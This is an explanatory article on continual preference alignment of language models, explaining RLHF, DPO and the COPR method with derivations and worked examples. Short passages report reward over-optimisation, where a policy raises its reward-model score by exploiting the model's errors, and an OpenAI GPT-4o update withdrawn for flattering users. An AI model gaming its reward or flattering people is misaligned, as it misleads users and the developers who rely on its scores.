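# Continual preference alignment of language models by optimal-policy regularisation

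## Preference training when feedback keeps arriving

Continual preference alignment means updating a language model on a sequence of datasets of human judgements while preserving what it learned from earlier ones. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers of chat assistants collect comparisons before release and continue afterwards, drawing on new tasks, subject areas and users. Training the current model on only the latest batch takes little compute, but it tends to damage what the model learned from older batches. Retraining on all batches together avoids this damage but takes more compute with every batch added.

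Much of the research looks for something in between. One proposal is Continual Optimal Policy Regularisation (COPR), which Zhang, Gui and colleagues presented in *COPR* (2025). It stores a target distribution over answers for each earlier task and penalises the model for drifting from that target. Understanding what the target is and what it protects requires knowing how ordinary, one-off preference training works.

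### Example answers, comparisons and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. Researchers call this distribution, written π(*y* | *x*), a policy, a word they took from reinforcement learning (training by reward). Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Supervised fine-tuning follows. As Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, the developer takes *N* prompts *x*ᵢ with good example answers *y*ᵢ and minimises the loss

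$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss falls as the model gives the example answers more probability. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the initial policy, the starting point for the first preference update.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for learning from people's judgements of answers. Good example answers are scarce, though most people can judge an answer they could not have written, and a formula for a good answer is hard to write down. The survey traces the approach to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The present form of the approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

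An early large example from the AI company Anthropic is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In one task, the workers chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first batch of data held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Such judgements are noisy, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

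To turn comparisons into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a number *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward, and makes the probability that people prefer one response depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

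A reward model, usually itself a language model adapted to output a single number, learns these rewards from the comparisons. Its parameters φ minimise the ranking loss

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 higher than the other response, and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 lower. Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training.

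### Reward minus a penalty for departure

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to score well on it without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref. In a single round of training the reference is normally the initial policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

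The first term is the average reward over prompts *x* from the training set *D* and responses *y* that the policy generates. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference, which is the average of log(π_θ(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that were improbable under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

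Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and that the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Moving to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and produces a KL divergence of 0.37. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.18, less than the gain in reward, so the move is worthwhile. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, and keeping the original probabilities is better than making this move. The optimal policy is the distribution that maximises average reward minus the penalty. It has a known formula, which COPR uses to build its targets.

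Developers usually optimise the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates responses, scores them and limits the size of each update. The penalty's effect varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

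$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big),\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the ranking loss again, with a log-ratio in place of the reward. A response scores higher the more probable it is under the policy relative to the reference. The method needs only a fixed set of preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues object that the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so training pushes the preferred response's probability towards one and the other's towards zero, and the reference constrains the policy less.

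RLHF has a different weakness. The policy trains against a reward model, which is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and can raise its score by exploiting the model's errors. Reward over-optimisation is the point at which the reward model's score keeps rising while people's liking for the answers stalls or falls. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then trained policies against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher scores. The test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes, as the researchers pointed out.

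Over-optimisation also occurs in deployed products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for role-play characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team measured how often the reward model scored the new response above the old version's response to the same prompt. Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on prompts from users, where successful versions had won between 50% and 65%, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a live test with randomly assigned users, one of the two measures of use hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team has since aimed for win rates near 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit and use rose again, but one failure and three successes are only enough evidence for a rule of thumb.

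### Why the feedback changes

People bring new kinds of requests to a deployed model, and the model gains abilities that nobody has yet given feedback on. During their project, Nie and colleagues several times changed the questions they asked annotators, partly because the characters had begun to generate images. A developer may also take a general assistant into a new domain such as law or medicine, where a good answer has a different tone and content.

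The people giving feedback also change. In *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue for continual alignment on the grounds that preferences differ between demographic groups, one person's preferences shift over time and social values change. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about a ChatGPT update it withdrew for excessive flattery, OpenAI conceded that one default personality cannot suit all of its 500 million weekly users. Revised rules are harder to handle because the developer wants the model to drop something it learned earlier. When they wrote, Wu and colleagues knew of no work on such unlearning within preference training.

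Old comparisons become outdated even when the users and rules stay the same, because training changes the model's answers. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learned from the initial policy's outputs, most of which deserve low rewards, so its scores become unreliable for the better answers that a trained policy produces. Bai and colleagues also found these better answers harder to tell apart. Their final reward model picked the preferred response 74% of the time on data from the earliest models and 67% on data from the latest.

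Companies update their models often enough for this to matter. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year since its launch, each with new post-training (the stages after pre-training). Meta's team deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Cursor, which sells a code editor, claims to train a new checkpoint (saved version) of its coding model on live users' behaviour every five hours. Code is a favourable case for such frequent updates because a user's next edit gives some sign of whether the last suggestion was good.

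### Iterated RLHF and what it costs

The established response to stale data is to collect fresh comparisons and train again on everything. In the procedure of Bai and colleagues, now known as iterated RLHF, the developer

1. trains the best policy that the present data allow;
2. puts that policy in front of crowdworkers and collects comparisons of its responses;
3. mixes the new comparisons with all the old ones;
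4. trains a new reward model on the mixture and a new policy against that reward model, and then returns to the second step.

The team called this "online" training but warned that this was an unusual use of the word, because each round produced a new model instead of continuing to train the last one. It ran the cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 further comparisons, all for helpfulness. RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's answers, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied.

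A controlled comparison supports the method. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons collected with the earliest models. A second learned from an equally large mixture, with one third of the data from the weekly rounds and another third from an intermediate stage. The settings were otherwise the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the datasets were the same size, the improvement came from fresher data rather than more data. The experiment provides little evidence about forgetting because the old comparisons stayed in the mixture throughout.

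Current production practice appears closer to this procedure than to updating one model indefinitely. Nie and colleagues start by fine-tuning the same Llama 3.1 model on a mix of recent user traffic and older general-purpose examples. OpenAI's post-training also starts from a pre-trained base model, according to the company's description quoted by Willison (2025) in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

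The main objection is expense. *RLHF Deciphered* calls the procedure effective but costly and slow, and Zhang and colleagues add that a change in preferences can require updating the fine-tuned model, the reward model and the policy in turn. The amount of data to process also grows quickly. If ten equal batches arrive one after another, retraining on all the data so far each time means processing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches, compared with ten if the model trains on each batch once.

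The developer must also keep every old comparison, and many of them contain conversations with real people. Chen and colleagues consider the privacy problem of storing raw samples unresolved. Meta's team checks user traffic for identifying information before it reaches annotators or training runs, which reduces the exposure but still leaves a growing archive to protect. Full retraining is impossible where a contract or privacy rule requires the developer to delete old conversations.

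### Forgetting, and the settings in which researchers study it

If the old data are gone, the developer can only train the latest model on the new batch. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new sharply degrades behaviour learned earlier. All tasks share the same parameters, and a loss computed on new data doesn't measure performance on old prompts. A change that improves summaries can therefore make answers to medical questions worse without this showing in the training metrics.

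The KL penalty gives only limited protection against forgetting. It measures departure on the prompts in the current batch, so behaviour on other prompts can shift without increasing the penalty. If each round takes the previous round's policy as its reference, the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change across rounds. The severity of forgetting also depends partly on model size. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are much less prone to it, so results from small models may not hold for large ones.

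Experiments usually follow one of two patterns. In task-incremental learning, the task changes from one stage to the next. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, train a model first to answer questions, then to summarise Reddit posts, and then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In domain-incremental learning, the task stays the same and the subject matter changes. To test this, they split human preference data from 18 subject areas into three groups of six, chosen so that a model trained on one group would do badly on the others.

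The usual remedy in both settings is a replay memory, a small stored sample of earlier tasks' data that the developer mixes into training on the new task. In the task-incremental experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the methods adapted for comparison with COPR replay 5% of the historical samples. A replay memory reduces storage and computation but does not remove the privacy problem, because the stored 5% are still raw samples.

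### Four measures of learning and retention

Researchers compare methods by scoring the model after each stage of training on every task seen so far. Let *a*ₖ,ⱼ be the score on task *j* after training on task *k*. Zhang and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1 from separately trained preference models, so any errors in those models affect the measures below. The following scores are invented for illustration.

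| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Average accuracy (AA) is the mean of the latest row:

$$AA_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}, \qquad AA_3 = \frac{0.76+0.64+0.88}{3} = 0.76$$

Average incremental accuracy (AIA) is the mean of the average accuracies at all stages so far. After the first task the average accuracy is 0.80, and after the second it is (0.84 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.77. Hence

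$$AIA_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} AA_i, \qquad AIA_3 = \frac{0.80+0.77+0.76}{3} \approx 0.777$$

A developer who releases the model after every stage will care about this figure, since users meet each intermediate version.

Backward transfer (BWT) compares the present score on each earlier task with the score just after the model had learned that task:

$$BWT_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(a_{k,j}-a_{j,j}\big), \qquad BWT_3 = \frac{(0.76-0.80)+(0.64-0.70)}{2} = -0.05$$

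A negative value indicates forgetting. A positive one means that later training improved the earlier tasks.

The forgetting measure (FM) takes the best earlier score on each old task as its baseline:

$$FM_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{i<k} a_{i,j}-a_{k,j}\Big), \qquad FM_3 = \frac{(0.84-0.76)+(0.70-0.64)}{2} = 0.07$$

The maximum runs over the stages at which the model had already trained on task *j*. In the example, training on task 2 raised the score on task 1 from 0.80 to 0.84. The forgetting measure includes the later loss of that gain and backward transfer does not, so the two differ in size. When no old task improves between stages, they are the same number with opposite signs.

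Neither retention measure means much without an accuracy figure beside it. A model that scored 0.50 on every task at every stage would have zero backward transfer and zero forgetting, because it had learned too little to forget.

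## The optimal policy as a training target

In COPR, Zhang and colleagues train the model to match the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, using answers that people have ranked. A formula gives this policy, so COPR does not have to maximise the objective by trial and error, as PPO does. The formula contains a sum that nobody can compute. It also needs a reward for each answer, but COPR has no reward model to supply one. Most of the method's design deals with these two problems.

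### Solving the penalised objective

The solution predates its use on chat assistants, and Zhang and colleagues trace it to reinforcement learning research from 2007. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive it in a few lines. Take a single prompt *x* and let π be any distribution over responses. The objective for that prompt is

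$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since *r*/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), the two terms then merge into one:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

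The denominator would itself be a distribution over responses if it summed to one. In general it sums to some other number, known as the partition function:

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing by *Z* gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence of π from π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). The choice of π has no effect on *Z*, which depends only on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward. That leaves the divergence. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions agree, so π\* is the one optimal policy.

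The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by exp(1/β). In the earlier example of a prompt with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.62 at β = 2. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, call this limit preference collapse because such a policy does not reflect minority preferences.

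The derivation allows π to be any distribution. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, shared across all prompts, so it may be unable to represent π\* exactly, and training may not reach the closest approximation it can represent.

In continual alignment, the reference policy for task *t* is π_{t−1}, the policy after training on the previous task. Each task therefore has its own optimal policy, which combines that task's reward with π_{t−1}.

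### Why *Z* is out of reach, and how it cancels

*Z* is a sum with one term for every possible response to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 fragments, and most useful answers are longer.

The sum can be estimated by sampling, because *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/β) over responses that the reference policy generates. Rafailov and colleagues think this takes too much computation to be practical. The estimate is even harder to make when β is small. At β = 0.1, their default for DPO, raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its weight in the average by about 22,000. A few rare responses with high rewards can therefore dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size will probably miss them.

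DPO gets rid of *Z* by subtraction. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels, and the remaining terms lead to the DPO loss.

COPR uses division. For each prompt the dataset holds a fixed set of *J* candidate answers, written 𝒴ₓ, which people have ranked. The sampling distribution of a policy is its probabilities on these candidates, rescaled to sum to one over the set. For the optimal policy of task *t* it is

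$$P_t^*(y\mid\mathcal{Y}_x)=\frac{\pi_t^*(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}_x}\pi_t^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}_x}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(x,y')/\beta\big)}$$

The factor 1/*Z* appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining sum has only *J* terms.

Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into δ(*x*), the average reward for the prompt, and an advantage, the answer's reward minus that average. The average contributes a factor of exp(δ(*x*)/β) to every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels and only the advantages remain. This suits the data, because people compare answers to the same prompt, and their rankings don't show whether one prompt's answers are better overall than another's.

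A small example shows the calculation. Suppose that a prompt has two candidates, A and B, to which the initial policy gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. People prefer A. With β = 1 and scores of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the unscaled values are

$$0.8\times e^{0.5}\approx 1.319,\qquad 0.2\times e^{-0.5}\approx 0.121$$

and the target for A is 1.319 / (1.319 + 0.121) ≈ 0.916, which leaves 0.084 for B. Adding 10 to both scores would multiply both values by *e*¹⁰ and leave the target unchanged. The odds on A have risen from 4 to 1 to about 10.9 to 1, a factor of *e*.

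The target depends on both the starting probabilities and the preference. If people had preferred B, its score of +0.5 would have raised B's target probability only to 0.405, and the policy would still have favoured A.

### From the candidates to the whole policy

Matching the target on a handful of answers is useful only if it also brings the policy closer to π\* as a whole. Zhang and colleagues offer a formal link between the two. Their Proposition 1 is that a policy π_θ equals π\* on all responses to a prompt if and only if the two policies have the same sampling distribution on every proper subset of at least two responses.

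One direction is immediate, because equal policies remain equal after rescaling. For the other, suppose that the sampling distributions agree on some subset. Each policy's probabilities then differ from the shared sampling distribution only by a constant, so the ratio π_θ(*y* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*) is the same for every *y* in that subset. The proof applies this to two overlapping subsets:

1. Pick any response *y*₁. On the set of all responses except *y*₁, the ratio is a constant γ₁.
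2. Pick another response *y*₂. On the pair {*y*₁, *y*₂}, the ratio is a constant γ₂.
3. Since *y*₂ belongs to both sets, γ₁ = γ₂. The ratio therefore has a single value γ over all responses, including *y*₁.
4. Both policies sum to one over all responses, so γ = 1 and the policies are equal.

The argument requires at least three possible responses, since with only two there is no subset to compare. It also requires every response to have nonzero probability, which is true of language models.

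The proposition shows that sampling distributions contain enough information to determine the whole policy. It requires agreement on every subset, but COPR's training uses only one candidate set for each prompt, often a single pair, so the proposition does not guarantee that training will determine the whole policy.

### When the ratios are right and the answers are still rare

The last step of the proof fails with few candidates because their probabilities need not sum to one, so γ can differ from 1. A policy can reproduce every ratio among the candidates' probabilities while giving the candidates much less probability in total.

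Suppose A and B are two answers among many. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.458 and 0.042, and the other half goes to answers that nobody has rated. A second policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.0458 and 0.0042. When rescaled to sum to 1 over the pair, both policies give 0.916 and 0.084, so the second matches the target exactly even though it produces an unrated answer 95% of the time. Here γ = 0.1.

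Zhang and colleagues calculate how far such a policy must be from the optimal one. Let *p* be the total probability that the optimal policy gives to the candidates. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)\;\ge\;\gamma p\log\gamma+(1-\gamma p)\log\frac{1-\gamma p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is zero at γ = 1 and grows as γ moves away from 1 in either direction. In the example, with *p* = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, it is 0.49, and raising *p* to 0.95 at the same γ gives 2.40.

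The fitting loss has no direct control over γ, so the method adds the ordinary likelihood loss from supervised fine-tuning, applied to the top-ranked answer only:

$$J_{\text{sft}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

This term uses the policy's actual probability, without rescaling it over the candidates. The candidates' total probability is always at least the probability of the best candidate, so raising the best candidate's probability also raises the minimum possible total. Zhang and colleagues also expect the term to make the text more fluent.

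They worry more about γ falling than rising, because the candidates' total probability can never exceed one, which limits any rise. This argument is convincing when *p* is close to one, but *p* is normally tiny for written answers. If each of the 100 fragments in an answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Under the formula, a rise in γ is the greater concern when *p* is small. At *p* = 0.05, letting γ fall to zero raises the bound only to 0.05, but moving all the probability onto the candidates raises it to 3.0. On this measure, the added loss could do more harm than the problem it addresses, at least if training continued long enough.

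The practical case for the likelihood loss is easier to accept, because people should sometimes get the kind of answer they preferred. In a comparison of two training runs, the run where the candidates' total probability fell far below normal also scored worse on held-out prompts. But the loss makes little difference to the final result. COPR's average accuracy over three tasks was 0.772 without it and 0.778 with it, and the reported spreads of 0.0036 and 0.0045 are nearly as large as the gap.

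Related methods have a similar weakness. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) analyses the gradients of the DPO loss and concludes that the loss lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. The analysis is theoretical and leaves experiments for later work. Adding a likelihood loss is a common remedy for these methods too. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO with such a term is guaranteed to avoid over-optimisation if the data cover the answers of one good policy. A weaker guarantee would require the data to cover the answers of every policy. The guarantee is for DPO, so it supports COPR's choice only by analogy.

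### Turning ranks into scores

The target still needs a score for every candidate. Zhang and colleagues compute each score from the candidate's rank, using what they call the moderate reward function.

They justify it by looking at the first steps of training a reward model. Suppose that all rewards start near zero and the model trains on every pair of *J* ranked answers. When two rewards are equal, the gradient of the ranking loss has a size of one half, so each comparison moves the winner up by η/2 and the loser down by η/2, where η is the step size. The answer at rank *j*, counting from the worst, wins *j* − 1 comparisons and loses *J* − *j*. Its reward becomes

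$$\frac{\eta}{2}(j-1)-\frac{\eta}{2}(J-j)=\eta\left(j-\frac{J+1}{2}\right)$$

With four answers, the rewards are evenly spaced at −1.5η, −0.5η, 0.5η and 1.5η. In the first version of COPR, from 2023, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the relation stops being linear as training continues and the rewards grow. However, they regard a lightly trained reward model as an advantage, citing work that attributes RLHF's robustness to reward models that do not fit their data too closely.

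The 2025 version of the function keeps the even spacing and adds a random width:

$$\text{Adv}(x,y_j)=r_x\cdot\frac{2j-J-1}{J-1},\qquad r_x\sim\text{Beta}(J-1,\,2)$$

The best answer scores *r*ₓ, the worst scores −*r*ₓ, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, so every score lies between −1 and 1.

Its parameters come from a simple model of where rewards might lie. If the *J* rewards were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that the gap between the highest and the lowest is at most *a* would be

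$$P(R\le a)=J(1-a)a^{J-1}+a^J$$

which is exactly the Beta(*J* − 1, 2) distribution. Its mean is (*J* − 1)/(*J* + 1), or one third for two candidates and three fifths for four. Strictly, the method draws a value for the whole range and then uses it as half the range, since the top and bottom scores differ by 2*r*ₓ. This matters little, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which the developer has to tune anyway.

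Human judgement therefore supplies only the order of the answers. The strength of the preference is drawn at random, from a distribution that is the same for a given number of candidates whatever the answers contain. A pair in which one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug may get a smaller gap than a pair whose answers differ only by a comma. With β still at 1, the draw affects the two answers in the example as follows.

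| Draw *r*ₓ | Score of A | Score of B | Target for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.830 |
| 0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 | 0.886 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.916 |
| 1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.967 |

With two candidates, three quarters of draws fall below 0.5, so the 2025 rule usually produces a weaker target than 0.916. The example's fixed scores of ±0.5 come from the 2024 version, in which Zhang and colleagues set the advantage to (2*j* − *J* − 1)/*J*. The 2023 version also allowed scores from a normal distribution. The 2025 paper's ablation experiments, which remove or replace parts of COPR one at a time, do not compare these rules, so it is unclear whether random scores work better than fixed ones.

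One person's ranking of two responses doesn't show how large the reward gap between them is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is log 9, or about 2.2, if 90% of people prefer the first response, and about 0.4 if 60% do. Telling these cases apart takes repeated judgements of the same pair, which are expensive to collect.

### A gap with a limit

Bounded scores are meant to stop the policy from becoming too certain. DPO sets no such limit, although Rafailov and colleagues included a weight that reduces the effect of pairs already in the right order. The weight depends on the scaled gap, which is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The weight is 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It never reaches zero, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap when all the labels for a pair agree. If some of the labels disagreed, the loss would have a minimum at a finite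 gap, but a typical preference dataset has one label per pair.

In a single round of training, developers can stop before the gap becomes extreme. This is harder in continual training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a replay memory brings back the same old pairs during each new task, and that DPO widens their gaps each time. COPR has a fixed target for each replayed pair, so once the policy has reached it, more training on that pair does not push the policy further.

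The protection this provides depends on β. The scores can change the odds between the best and the worst answer by a factor of at most exp(2/β). This limit is about 7.4 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is nearly 500 million, which is too loose to prevent collapse in practice. Even the modest scores of ±0.5 would then put the target for A at 0.99999. Zhang and colleagues accept that the developer must choose a suitable β, and point out that RLHF and DPO already have this setting.

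Like COPR, identity preference optimisation (IPO), also from 2023, has a finite target. It replaces DPO's loss with a squared one. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, the loss for a pair with scaled gap *g* is (*g* − 1)², which is zero at *g* = 1 and rises on either side. For a pair with fixed scores of ±0.5, COPR's target has the same gap, so both methods would move A from 0.8 to 0.916 at β = 1. The methods differ on longer rankings, where COPR spreads several answers over the range, and when the width is random. There is some evidence that a finite target helps. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), another survey, describes an experiment on a small artificial choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The problem has none of the complications of a language model, so the result mainly confirms the mathematics.

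### Squared log differences

The last choice is how to measure the distance between the model and its target. Let *P*_θ be the sampling distribution of the policy in training. The 2025 paper averages squared differences between logarithms over the candidates and the prompts of the task:

$$J_{\text{fit}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\left[\frac{1}{J}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}_x}\big(\log P_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{Y}_x)-\log P_t^*(y\mid\mathcal{Y}_x)\big)^2\right]$$

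In the running example, the initial loss is 0.383, the average of 0.018 for A and 0.748 for B. Most of it comes from B because B's probability has to fall by more than half, while A's has to rise by only about a seventh.

Earlier versions used the KL divergence. In the form *D*_KL(*P*_θ ‖ *P*\*), it weights each answer by its probability under the current policy. The candidates may come from people or other models, so the policy may give an excellent answer a very low probability. Zhang and colleagues object that the divergence then gives that answer almost no weight, although the policy most needs to learn it.

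The effect is visible in the size of the training step. Suppose the target probability is 0.5 for each answer in a pair. One policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.4, and another gives it 0.01. Under the KL divergence, the gradient with respect to the gap between the two log-probabilities is 0.097 for the first policy and 0.045 for the second, so the policy much further from the target receives the smaller correction. With squared log differences, the gradients are 0.21 and 3.88, so that policy receives the larger correction.

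This objection applies to only one direction of the divergence. The reverse, *D*_KL(*P*\* ‖ *P*_θ), weights answers by their target probabilities, so an unfamiliar but highly ranked answer would keep its influence. The PyTorch code printed in the 2024 version computes this reverse direction, although the equation beside it gives the other. However, the reverse direction gives little weight to answers with low target probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues want every candidate to count equally.

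Equal weights also have a drawback. The squared loss depends on probability ratios, so the penalty is the same for a bad answer given 1% probability instead of 0.1% as for a good answer given 5% instead of 50%, although users would notice the second error far more often.

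## How stored targets limit forgetting

The squared loss fits the policy to one task's target. If training only fitted each new target in turn, the policy would gradually move away from the earlier ones. Ideally, it would stay close to each task's optimal policy, measured on that task's own prompts, for all the tasks so far. Zhang and colleagues start from this goal but assume that most of the old data are gone. COPR therefore fits the new target while limiting the policy's drift from the old targets on a small sample of old prompts.

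### One update in order

Suppose that a policy has learned *t* − 1 tasks and that rankings for task *t* arrive. The developer

1. starts from the previous policy π_{t−1}, which is also the reference policy;
2. computes the target *P*\*_t for each new prompt's candidates, using the probabilities under π_{t−1} and the scores derived from the ranking;
3. measures how far π_{t−1} already is from each earlier task's stored target, and records these distances as thresholds;
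4. takes a batch of new and old samples, and computes the fitting loss on the new ones and the drift on the old ones;
5. adjusts the weight of each old task and the policy's parameters, then returns to step 4 until training has gone through the data once;
6. adds a random sample of task *t*'s data, with its targets, to the replay memory.

During the first task the memory is empty, so COPR only fits the target. The loss on the new task is the fitting loss plus the likelihood loss on the best answer:

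$$J_t(\theta)=J_{\text{fit}}(\theta)+J_{\text{sft}}(\theta)$$

For an earlier task *i*, let *R*ᵢ be its part of the replay memory. The drift is the fitting loss with that task's stored target in place of the new one:

$$\Delta_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R_i}\left[\frac{1}{J}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}_x}\big(\log P_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{Y}_x)-\log P_i^*(y\mid\mathcal{Y}_x)\big)^2\right]$$

Each old task has a threshold *d*ᵢ, and COPR minimises *J*ₜ subject to the constraint

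$$C_i(\theta)=\Delta_i(\theta)-d_i\le 0\qquad (i=1,\dots,t-1)$$

### The size of one penalty

In the running example, the stored target is 0.916 for answer A and 0.084 for answer B. Suppose that training on a later task has lowered the policy's probability for A to 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for B. The squared log differences are

$$\left(\log\frac{0.70}{0.916}\right)^2\approx 0.07,\qquad \left(\log\frac{0.30}{0.084}\right)^2\approx 1.61$$

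and their average, the drift on this prompt, is about 0.84. Nearly all of it comes from B. Both probabilities have changed by the same amount, but B's is now more than three times its target, while A's is still three quarters of its own.

Drift in the other direction incurs a larger penalty. If the policy's probability for A had risen from 0.916 to 0.99, the average would be 2.27, because B's probability would have fallen to about an eighth of its target. The constraint therefore limits both forgetting an old preference and becoming overconfident about it. It also applies when the developer wants the old preference to change.

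### A threshold that starts where the policy is

COPR sets each threshold by measuring the drift before the first step of the new task. With θ⁰ for the parameters at that moment,

$$d_i=\Delta_i(\theta^0)$$

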